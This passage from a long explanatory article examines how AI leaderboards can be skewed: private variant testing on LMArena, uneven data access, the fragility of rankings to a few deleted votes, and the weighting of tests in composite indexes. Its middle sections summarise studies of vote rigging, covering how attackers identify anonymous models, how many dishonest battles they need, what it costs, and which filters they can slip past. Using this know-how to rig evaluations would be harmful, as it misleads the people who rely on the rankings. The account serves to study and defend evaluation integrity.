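LMArena replied that this was ordinary statistical noise and that the paper had left out the confidence intervals. The revised version includes them, at about ±21 points for each copy. Two equal models with intervals that wide would differ by 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 isn't surprising. LMArena was right that the experiment doesn't reveal a fault in the scoring, but the experiment shows that a developer can gain several places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better result, which was the researchers' point.

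They also tested two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point difference is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34, so voters probably did like one version more. With the noise subtracted, this pair suggests a standard deviation of about 24 points between candidates, close to the spread in the revised simulation. But one pair is very weak evidence, and the paper describes the two figures as the extremes of the scores the models obtained. LMArena has the results of hundreds of private tests and could settle the question by publishing the typical spread without naming any developer.

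### Who got the battles and the data

Arena didn't show all models equally often. Singh and colleagues calculated a sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which a model took part. The highest daily rate for any model from Google or OpenAI was 34%, compared with 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and just over 3% for Reka and the Allen Institute.

These maximums exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a company with more models has more chances of an unusually high day, and Google had 25 models in the sample while Reka had one. Some of the daily samples were also small. OpenAI's 34% came from 100 battles on 28 February 2025 and was for GPT-4.5, which was a day old and so due for extra battles under Arena's rules.

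Google's figure is less likely to be due to chance. Two private Google variants, "enigma" and "goblin", filled 88 of the 304 places for models in the 152 battles the researchers collected on 31 January 2025. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. That policy could cover unreleased models too, but volunteers still spent much of their time that day testing two products for Google.

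Developers get more data when their models appear in more battles. A developer that runs a model on its own servers sees every prompt that Arena sends to the model. If another company hosts the model, the developer usually has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data on its own models. Private variants also bring in more data, and Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

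The researchers estimated each developer's share of all the data by counting the battles that included its models. OpenAI had received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models as a group had 61.4%, while 83 open-weight models had 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%. In this classification, both kinds of open model can be downloaded, but open-weight models have more restrictive licenses.

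LMArena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models left out open-weight ones such as Llama and Google's Gemma. With these included, it put the share of open models at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open, since the two open categories in the revised paper add up to 38.6%. The larger inequality is between companies, partly because any rule that favors strong or new models will give more battles to a company with several popular ones. The extra prompts can then help that company train its next model.

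### How much a developer can gain by training on Arena's prompts

Past prompts are useful because many of them come back. The researchers examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the monthly totals by 20.1% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting those with very similar wording. Arena later limited repeated prompts, which probably reduced the value of knowing the most common ones.

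The mix of prompts also changes, so recent data is more useful than old data. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A developer with a steady supply of recent data would have anticipated the increase and could have given Russian more weight in training.

To measure the benefit of training on Arena conversations, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model. These conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest was general material on following instructions, mathematics, code and other languages. Everything else about the training was the same. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better answer to each prompt. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge,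 to check other abilities.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. If the win rates carried over to human votes, the gain would be about 200 points on Arena's scale.

LMArena answered that gains on Arena-Hard don't carry over to Arena, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts judged by a language model, with no human votes. The researchers point to a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena's own rankings. But that figure was measured across a varied group of models and may not hold for a model trained on very similar prompts, since such training could raise the automatic judge's scores more than it raises people's ratings. The 200 points are therefore a guess at the most a small, lightly trained model might gain. Leading models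 have already been trained extensively on conversations and would probably gain much less.

The MMLU column is meant to show that the improvement was specific to Arena. It shows that the training didn't add knowledge, but few people would expect practice at conversation to raise a multiple-choice score. MMLU scores also didn't fall steadily as Arena data increased, since the version with the most Arena data did better than the one with 30%. A test on fresh conversations from a different group of users would have been more informative, because the gain would remain there only if the model had become better at answering people, rather than just learning Arena's peculiarities.

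Arena's users have some peculiarities. Singh and colleagues mention a released set of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The experimental Maverick shows how far a developer can go in adapting a model to these users. Meta probably did this by changing the style of the answers more than their content. The case became famous because the tuned version differed from the released one. When a company tunes the model it sells, outsiders have no second version to compare it with. The Decoder wrote that other developers were probably optimizing for the leaderboard in similar ways.

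### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues' last complaint was that Arena removed models without notice. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but they found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles in March and April 2025, which they called silent deprecation. Arena had retired or stopped showing 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. This difference is fairly small, and much of it could come from open models being older or weaker. The lack of notice was the clearer failure, and LMArena promised to mark retired models.

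Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain. The researchers simulated battles among four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first thousand battles were mostly on the first task, and the next thousand mostly on the second. When D stayed throughout, its later wins offset its early losses. Removing D halfway changed the final ranking of the four models, because B's early wins still counted but B no longer faced D on the task where D was stronger.

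This matters little for first place, because the leading models are usually new and are compared on the same mix of prompts. It matters more for old models in the middle of the table, whose scores partly reflect what people were asking a year or two earlier. The researchers also warned that removing many models could split the rest into groups with no matches linking them, even through common opponents, which would make scores impossible to compare between groups. They demonstrated this in a simulation but didn't show that it had happened on Arena.

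### The rules since 2025

Arena's 2026 rule requires the tested and released models to be identical. Meta's experimental Maverick differed from the version Meta released, so it would have lost its second place under this rule.

The label LMArena proposed in its response became the "preliminary" mark, which warns readers but doesn't stop a model from ranking first. Every battle now includes a public model, so two private variants like "enigma" and "goblin" can no longer be paired with each other.

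Private testing continues, and variants that developers never release get no public score. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a small number of variants, for example three at a time. LMArena had instead planned to tell all developers that they could test several, capacity permitting. That makes access fairer but doesn't fix the statistical problem, and could make it more common.

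There are good reasons not to publish every score. Developers want feedback on unfinished models, and a table full of abandoned experiments would confuse readers who can't use any of them. Arena could instead calculate a listed model's score only from votes cast after the developer chose it. The errors that helped the model win the private test would then no longer affect its score, though Arena would have to wait for a few thousand new votes. A company with 27 candidates would still have an advantage over one with a single candidate, but only to the extent that its chosen model was better at winning votes.

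## How few votes it takes to change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested whether a handful of votes could change a model's rank, using 57,477 human votes that Chatbot Arena had released. When they deleted two of the votes and recalculated the scores, the first and second models swapped places. Both were preview versions of GPT-4, so the data are old, but Arena still calculates its scores in much the same way.

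### Finding the votes that matter most

Trying every possible pair of votes would take about 1.65 billion recalculations, so Huang and colleagues instead estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. In the Bradley-Terry model, as in Elo, a vote's contribution depends largely on how far the result differs from the expected one. If a strong model should win 90% of its battles against a weak one, a win adds 0.1 and a loss takes away 0.9, so one upset cancels nine expected wins. Each vote also matters less when a model has more votes.

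The method starts with the two models closest in score, deletes the votes with the largest estimated effects, and recalculates all the scores exactly, so every change of leader it finds is real. It can still miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader, because some votes have a large effect only when deleted together.

Both deleted votes were upsets. The second-placed GPT-4 preview had lost to Vicuna-13B on a question about packaging Python code, and to a model ranked 45th on a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When the researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it rated the GPT-4 preview's answer clearly better each time. The voters may have been careless or may have had reasons that GPT-5.1 had no way to detect.

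The team ran the same test on other rankings, including two from sports. The last column uses a stricter way of deciding who leads. It shows how many deletions changed the group of models that share an interval rank of 1.

| Ranking | Votes or games | Deleted to change the leader | Share | Deleted to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
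| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | – |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | 40 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.16% | – |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 |

MT-bench is a set of 80 carefully written questions, and most of the people who judged the answers were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and better questions made its ranking sturdier. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and GPT-4 was well ahead of the runner-up, Claude-v1. The ranking also held up fairly well when an AI judged the answers instead of experts.

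The basketball result also suggests that bad judges aren't the main reason first place changes so easily. The score decides who wins a basketball game, yet deleting 17 of nearly 110,000 games was enough to change the top team. When the top competitors are close, a small change in the data can reorder them, even if the data is good.

### A fragile lead is often just a tie

These results look more dramatic than they are when stated as a share of all votes, because most votes have little to do with the top two models. In November 2026, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points. If Carbon won about half of its 4,262 battles, against opponents of similar strength, deleting about 85 of its wins would erase the lead. Those 85 votes are less than 0.001% of all votes on the text leaderboard, but 2% of the votes in Carbon's battles.

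Turning about 43 of Carbon's wins into losses would have the same effect. Chance alone could easily cause a swing that large, since the number of wins in 4,262 even battles has a standard deviation of about 33. The printed intervals already show that Carbon and Argon are too close to rank with confidence, and the deletion test mostly confirms this.

Huang and colleagues checked how much of the fragility came from close scores. When they removed the second-placed model from the data, changing the leader took 38 deleted votes instead of two. When they also removed the third- to fifth-placed models, it took 63. A wider lead therefore makes first place much harder to change, although 63 votes is still only 0.1% of the total.

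Deleting votes at random is far less likely to change the leader. The researchers deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 each time, and the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In every other ranking they tested, it stayed the same in all 100. Losing some votes to a technical fault would therefore be unlikely to change the leader unless the top models were nearly tied. The worst case would occur only if someone deliberately removed the most influential votes, or if those votes were lost through very bad luck.

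Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) reached similar results in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, a replication that used the same Chatbot Arena votes. They changed the leader by deleting five votes, reversing three or adding nine. On WebDev Arena they needed 179 deletions, compared with 18 in the earlier paper. Unless the teams' different calculations explain this gap, the newer search missed a much smaller set of votes, so these figures are best read as upper limits on how many votes are needed.

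They also tried a stricter definition of success that required the challenger's whole interval to lie above that of the model it replaced. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. On the Chatbot Arena data, for example, swapping two models around 22nd place took 12 reversed votes instead of one. Most of these comparisons were well down the rankings, where scores are often crowded, so the factor of 13 may not apply at the top.

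The rest of the ranking was much more stable than first place. Thirty carefully chosen reversals lowered Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, to about 0.985. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. Such changes matter to someone betting on first place but are unlikely to affect a choice between a strong model and a weak one.

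### Careless voters

Some votes are bad because the voter didn't care. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tracked three models in the same Chatbot Arena data. Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved one model up five places and another down five, and left the third unchanged. All three were in the middle of the table, between 21st and 39th, and together they appeared in under 10% of the votes, so small changes in score could move them a long way.

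Random votes don't favor anyone, which limits the harm they do at the top. Suppose careful voters prefer model A to model B 51% of the time and 10% of voters choose at random. A's share is then

0.9 × 51% + 0.1 × 50% = 50.9%

A still leads, but by slightly less. Careless votes shrink real differences and add noise, so Arena needs more votes to find the leader. With enough votes, it should still find the right one.

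Removing careless votes is hard because honest people disagree so often. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to compare the reasoning, writing style and other qualities of answers to open-ended questions. The students' agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. Removing every vote that most people disagreed with would therefore also remove many honest ones. Zhao and colleagues think careless users would be easier to spot than careless votes, since people who disagree on single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall.

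### Voters with a favorite

Hostile voters do more damage because all their votes push in the same direction. If 2% of the people comparing A and B always choose B, A's share falls to

0.98 × 51% = 49.98%

and B takes the lead. In this example, 2% of hostile voters achieve what 10% of careless ones can't. Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast when they gave their three models 10% dishonest votes in their favor. All three rose, by four, seven and nine places.

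To vote this way, an attacker has to recognize the models behind the anonymous answers, which several teams have shown is often possible. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, estimated how many votes such an attacker would need. The team worked with Chatbot Arena's developers and simulated the attack on about 1.7 million past votes, assuming the attacker recognized the favored model 95% of the time. The table shows what it would have taken to move each model to first place in the 2024 ranking.

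| Starting place | Honest votes the model had | Dishonest votes needed | Battles the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 4th | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| 5th | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Arena chooses which models appear in each battle, and the one the attacker favors seldom appears, so the attacker must start 45,000 battles to cast 696 votes. Starting that many battles is much harder to hide than casting the votes.

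*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also use battles that don't include the favored model. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can help the favorite, for instance by lowering a rival's score. In a simulation, also on 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 dishonest votes raised a model by about four places when the attacker used only that model's battles and about ten when the attacker used all battles. A few hundred votes could be enough for a smaller rise. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. But the models started around 92nd place on average, where rivals are easier to pass.

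These studies describe the Arena of 2024, and newer simulations give similar results. In *InterPol* (2026), moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first took 45,800 battles, or 22,200 if the attacker also voted against higher-ranked rivals. *Leaderboard Hacking* started with about 100,000 votes on 55 models and added up to 10,000 dishonest ones. Some models rose as many as 20 places, and gains of two or three places took under 2% of the votes. Models in second to fourth place were the hardest to move, partly because they had more votes.

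Having many votes therefore gives a model's rank some protection, but a new model has much less. Carbon reached first place with 4,262 votes, so about 90 more losses to similar opponents would have tied it with Argon, regardless of the 9 million votes on other models.

### What the plus-or-minus figure leaves out

Arena's confidence intervals account for random variation in the votes but not for dishonest voters. If A wins 51% of honest votes but 2% of all voters always choose B, A's measured win rate falls to 49.98%, and collecting more votes only narrows the interval around that wrong figure. Dishonest votes can even make a score look more certain, because Arena counts them as extra evidence.

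The usual calculation also treats every vote as independent. As *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes, Arena's released data don't identify the voters, and one person may have cast many votes. Ten votes from one person contain less information than ten votes from ten people. A standard correction for this is

variance multiplier = 1 + (votes per person − 1) × correlation between their votes

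If everyone cast ten votes, and each voter's votes had a correlation of 0.05, the variance would be multiplied by 1.45, so an interval of ±10 should be about ±12. No one outside Arena knows the real correlation.

Huang and colleagues present their deletion test as a complement to intervals, partly because it doesn't require the votes to be independent. It can show that a lead depends on a few votes, but not whether those votes were dishonest.

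### Defences

Without any defences, the attack in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* would cost about $440, nearly all of it to prepare the tool that recognizes the favored model. Arena already had bot checks and other protections at the time, so this was never the price of attacking the real site. The team considered several ways to raise the cost:

- requiring people to log in, so that an attacker has to obtain many accounts
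- limiting how many votes each account can cast
- looking for accounts whose choices differ from those of ordinary users
- adding a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, to each vote
- ignoring or giving less weight to prompts that somebody has already used

The last measure would cost the attacker about $2.20 per battle, because the attacker would have to prepare for each new prompt. At 45,000 battles, moving the second-placed model to first would cost about $99,000. The team acknowledged that no defence can stop a rich attacker who hires enough real people.

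Another proposal was to add random noise to the published scores, so that attackers who vote in line with the public ranking to look like ordinary voters could be detected. Adding more noise makes it possible to detect more attackers but makes the ranking less accurate. The method would be particularly unsuitable for a leaderboard used to settle bets, because the noise could determine which model ranks first.

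Min and colleagues tested simpler filters. Suspending users who gave the same response many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the crudest strategy, but an attacker could avoid suspension by varying the votes. Another filter discarded votes against a clear favorite. At its strictest setting, their best attack strategies still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten. Even if it worked better, this filter would be a bad idea because it also discards honest votes for the weaker model, making strong models look stronger than they are.

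According to Zhao and colleagues, in 2024 Arena used two bot-detection services, limited daily votes from each internet address and compared users' choices with past voting. That October, the team sent 100 automated queries to the live site and still managed to cast votes, choosing only ties to avoid helping any model. Arena was adding logins and another CAPTCHA when the Google-led team published its paper in January 2025.

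Since then, Arena has limited repeated prompts and begun excluding users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It still invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like, although it may limit them in practice. Its April 2026 policy doesn't explain how it detects fraud. Keeping the details from attackers is sensible, but outsiders therefore can't tell whether the attacks simulated in 2025 and 2026 would get past the current filters.

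### Whether betting makes manipulation worthwhile

Developers have always had a reason to want a higher rank, and betting now gives anyone with an account a reason too. By June 2026, traders had exchanged about $1.85 million on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of that month, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30*. Other contracts are much smaller, such as the one in Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026), with about $8,000 traded across four outcomes.

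Trading volume exaggerates what a manipulator could earn, because the same shares can change hands many times and a large purchase drives up the price. Someone who bought 10,000 shares at 30 cents each would pay $3,000 and make a $7,000 profit if the bet won. That would cover a $440 attack but not a $99,000 one, so the financial motive for an attack depends heavily on how good Arena's defences are.

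The number of votes needed also depends on the question. Swapping Carbon and Argon in November 2026 would still have left Google as the leading company. To put Meta first, an attacker would have had to raise Muse Wonder by 16 points. Muse Wonder had 16,158 votes, so under the same assumptions as before, this would have taken about 780 extra wins, roughly nine times as many as tying Carbon and Argon.

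A case from music shows why people worry about manipulation. Spotify removed more than 500,000 streams it considered artificial after a song briefly topped a US chart on which Kalshi had a contract. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes the case and names Arena's rankings as another possible target. Castle sells bot detection, so it benefits if people take the threat seriously, but it acknowledges that no public proof links the streams to the bets.

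The evidence is weaker still for Arena. An anonymous poster claimed online to have manipulated its votes and made at least $10,000 from bets, but the claim is unverified. Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The documented cases of automated voting come from research, including Zhao and colleagues' study and *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in which the researchers voted for ties. The simulations show that manipulation was feasible under their assumptions, but they don't show that anyone has changed which model actually ranked first.

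Arena could check whether unusual accounts become more active in the days before a large contract settles, and whether their votes favor one company. Nobody else can run this check because the public data don't identify voters.

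## Composite indexes: how the choice of tests picks the leader

The publisher of a composite index decides which tests to include and how much each one counts, and those decisions can change which model leads. The index doesn't use votes, so voters' tastes and votes for a favorite model can't affect the ranking.

Suppose model A scores 70 on a coding test and 50 on a science test, while model B scores 60 and 58. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 59. If coding counts for 40% and science for 60%, the scores are

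A: 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58

B: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 58 = 58.8

and B leads. A is ahead only if coding has more than about 44% of the weight. Nothing in the test results shows whether 40% or 50% is the right weight for coding. The prompt mix raises the same problem for votes, except that there the visitors set the proportions without meaning to.

### Nine tests in the Intelligence Index

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, one of the most closely watched composites. The table lists the nine tests in version 5.0.1, from November 2026, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes them. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each have a quarter of the weight.

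| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Tasks | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with many files | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 5% | 657 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 | 3 |
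| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs done by typing commands | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| Science | CritPt, hard subset | Research problems in physics | 10% | 40 | 5 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

The tests vary in how much judgment their grading requires. Programs check the results of AutomationBench, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench tests, which together have 40% of the weight. For AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, another 25%, a language model compares each short answer with a key. The remaining 35% depends at least partly on a language model's judgment of longer work. Part of the AA-Briefcase score comes from AI judges that compare two submissions and choose the one with the better analysis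 or the more professional presentation.

Artificial Analysis draws those judges from a panel of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models to limit favoritism towards any one family. GDP.pdf, FrontierCode and AA-Omniscience each use an OpenAI model as their only grader. The GDP.pdf grader isn't shown which model wrote the answer, and it checks one narrow criterion at a time, which leaves limited room for bias. The choice of grader can still matter. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed several graders in August and updated one test, most models moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

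Some weights also reflect a judgment about what intelligence is. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience, the share of questions a model gets right, makes up 10% of the index. Another 5% depends on how often the model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. The rate of such wrong answers fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. At a weight of 5%, that improvement adds about 2 points to the index score, while Astra's 4-point gain in accuracy adds only 0.4. Someone who just wants the most correct answers might reasonably choose different weights.

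### How precise the index is

Several of the tests are small. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). On 66 tasks, that gap is fewer than five tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the technical jobs people might want done, the usual formula gives Astra's score a margin of

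1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 66) = 0.12

or 12 percentage points. Running each task three times reduces the luck in a single attempt, but the model is still facing the same 66 tasks.

Combining the tests by their weights averages out much of this error. Repeating the calculation for every test except AA-Briefcase, which has no simple pass rate, gives a margin of at most about 3 points on the whole index. When two models take the same tests, part of the error affects both, so the gap between them is more certain than if they had taken different tasks. A one-point lead is still weak evidence about work that the tests don't cover.

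### The same models in different versions

Updates to the Artificial Analysis index are the best evidence that test selection matters, because each one changes the tests while the models stay the same. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced three of the ten tests in version 3.0. Aigazine lists the scores from just before the change, and The Decoder lists the scores from after it.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
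|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 73 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |

Gemini 3 Pro fell from a tie for first place to third, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed it. The gaps are small, so the new order may be partly chance. But a company advertising Gemini as joint leader in December would have had to stop in January, even though none of the models had changed.

First place changed again in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 on 4 September, with Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Version 4.3 followed within days, replacing one test of automated office work with another and moving to a newer version of Terminal-Bench. By 9 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 points. Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on both new tests, though Artificial Analysis noted that Fable 5.1 still led on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a scientific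 coding test. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol also grew from four points to six.

Artificial Analysis had been planning these changes for months as part of version 5, and its announcement of version 4.3 said that each one "stands on its own merits". There is no reason to think it chose them to help OpenAI. But even an honest update can decide which company can call its model the leader, and outsiders cannot know in advance when an update will come.

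Scores from different versions aren't comparable either. Claude Opus 5 led in August with 63 points on version 4.1.1. A month later, two newer models shared first place with 53. GPT-6 Astra went from 53 points on version 4.3 to 57 on the version in use in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. A reader who treated these scores as a trend would wrongly conclude that the best models got worse in September and that GPT-6 Astra, which hadn't changed, later improved.

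### Why tests wear out

Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests mainly because models get too good at them. A test is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum, so it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, finds that a test usually takes one to three years to saturate. Because of saturation, Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June 2026 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September. The three tests it had removed in January had long featured in AI companies' marketing, according to VentureBeat.

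The tests in the index changed quickly in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed nine tests for version 4.1 in June. By November, five of them, with 54% of the weight, had left the index, and newer versions had replaced the other four. One of the five was GDPval-AA, a test of office work that had the highest weight in June, at 20%.

A saturated test loses most of its influence on who leads, even if its official weight stays the same. Suppose two tests each count for 10% of the index. On one, the leading models score between 94% and 96%, so it can separate them by at most 0.2 points on the index. On the other, they score between 30% and 60%, so it can separate them by up to 3 points, 15 times as much.

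Removing easy questions has a similar effect. The CritPt subset in the index leaves out the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. If one of those models solved 63 of the 70 problems and another solved 60, the gap on the full set would be 4.3 percentage points. On the remaining 40 problems, they would have solved 33 and 30, a gap of 7.5 points. Removing the easy problems makes real differences easier to see, but it magnifies chance differences by the same factor.

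### Leaked questions

Contamination can raise a score without any gain in ability. Suppose a model would normally answer half the questions on a test correctly, but a fifth of the questions and their answers were in its training data. If it gets all of those right, its score is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

On a test with a weight of 10%, the extra ten percentage points add one point to the index, which would have broken the September tie.

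Artificial Analysis's main defense is to use tests whose questions or solutions aren't public. These tests had 20% of the weight in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5.0.1. It also removed 600 published questions from AA-Omniscience. An agent with internet access can also cheat by looking up the answer during the test, so FrontierCode scores an attempt as zero if its scanner detects this.

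Private tests also have drawbacks. Artificial Analysis still has to send the tasks to the developers' servers to run commercial models, so the questions are not perfectly secret. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes, as OpenAI's staff did with SWE-bench Verified, so readers have to trust the publisher more as the share of private tests grows. Private tests are probably still worth using to rank the leading models, since their developers have the most to gain from training on public questions.

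### Effort settings and refusals

A model's rank also depends on its reasoning effort setting. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the version with high reasoning effort ranked first on the Intelligence Index. CSET noted that it beat its rivals by only a few percentage points in most cases and trailed slightly on some benchmarks. GPT-5 with minimal effort ranked below GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, pointed out this contrast in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced. ChatGPT chose the version automatically unless a user paid for control over it, so people who asked "GPT-5" a question could get either one.

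The effort setting affected the ranking of later models too. On version 3.0 of the index, GPT-5.2 scored 73 at its highest effort and 67 at medium effort, which would have placed it behind Claude Opus 4.5 instead of level with Gemini 3 Pro. Many published rankings show only the best setting, which is fair for comparing what models can do at most but less helpful to someone who will use a cheaper setting every day. In September, GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort. Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task and got the same score as Astra at maximum effort.

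Testers also have to decide how to score a model that declines to answer. When Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests to Claude Fable 5, testers could either count a failure or pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis passed the requests to Opus, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus answered about 8% of the tasks. In June, this combination led version 4.1 with 60 points, and Opus 4.8 alone was second with 56.

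Fable 5's lead may have depended on counting Opus's answers to the blocked tasks. If Opus did about as well on those tasks as on the others, it contributed roughly 0.08 × 56, or 4.5 points. Without those points, Fable 5 would have scored about 55.5, roughly level with Opus. Both methods are defensible, since many customers would use the combination, while the stricter score describes Fable 5 alone. In any case, Fable 5 was unavailable when Artificial Analysis published version 4.1, so a customer looking for the best model that week would have had to use the second-ranked one.

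### One scale for models that took different tests

The Intelligence Index needs a result for every model on every test. Epoch AI's alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index, can combine incomplete results collected over many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind funded the work and two of its staff co-wrote the paper. This is a potential conflict of interest because the index ranks Google's models, though the paper ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 first.

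The method gives each model m a capability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, on the same scale. It then predicts the model's score on the benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, with the benchmark in place of the second competitor. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, α, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model one unit above the difficulty would score 73% on a test with a slope of 1 and 98% on a test with a slope of 4. A steep slope means that the tasks are about equally hard, so a model that can do one needs only slightly more capability to do nearly all of them.

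Models that took different tests can be compared if other models took both. Suppose model A scored 73% on test 1 and model B scored 50% on test 2. Model C took both, scoring 50% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. If both tests have a slope of 1, C's scores mean that test 2 is one unit harder than test 1. A's capability is one unit above the difficulty of test 1, and B's capability equals the difficulty of test 2, so A and B are equally capable even though their scores differ by 23 percentage points.

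In practice, the slopes are unknown too, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of the squared errors in the predicted scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling every C and D and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

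Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, out of a possible 6,802, so about four fifths of the results were missing. The team left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. For the rest, the method in effect assumes that a model would have done about as well on the missing tests as its other results suggest. If developers mainly publish good results, that assumption will make their models look better than they are.

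Nobody sets weights in this index, but the choice of benchmarks still acts as a weighting. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a publisher splits one benchmark into two similar halves, and the same questions then count about twice as much. They also say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, which would favour models that are strong in those areas.

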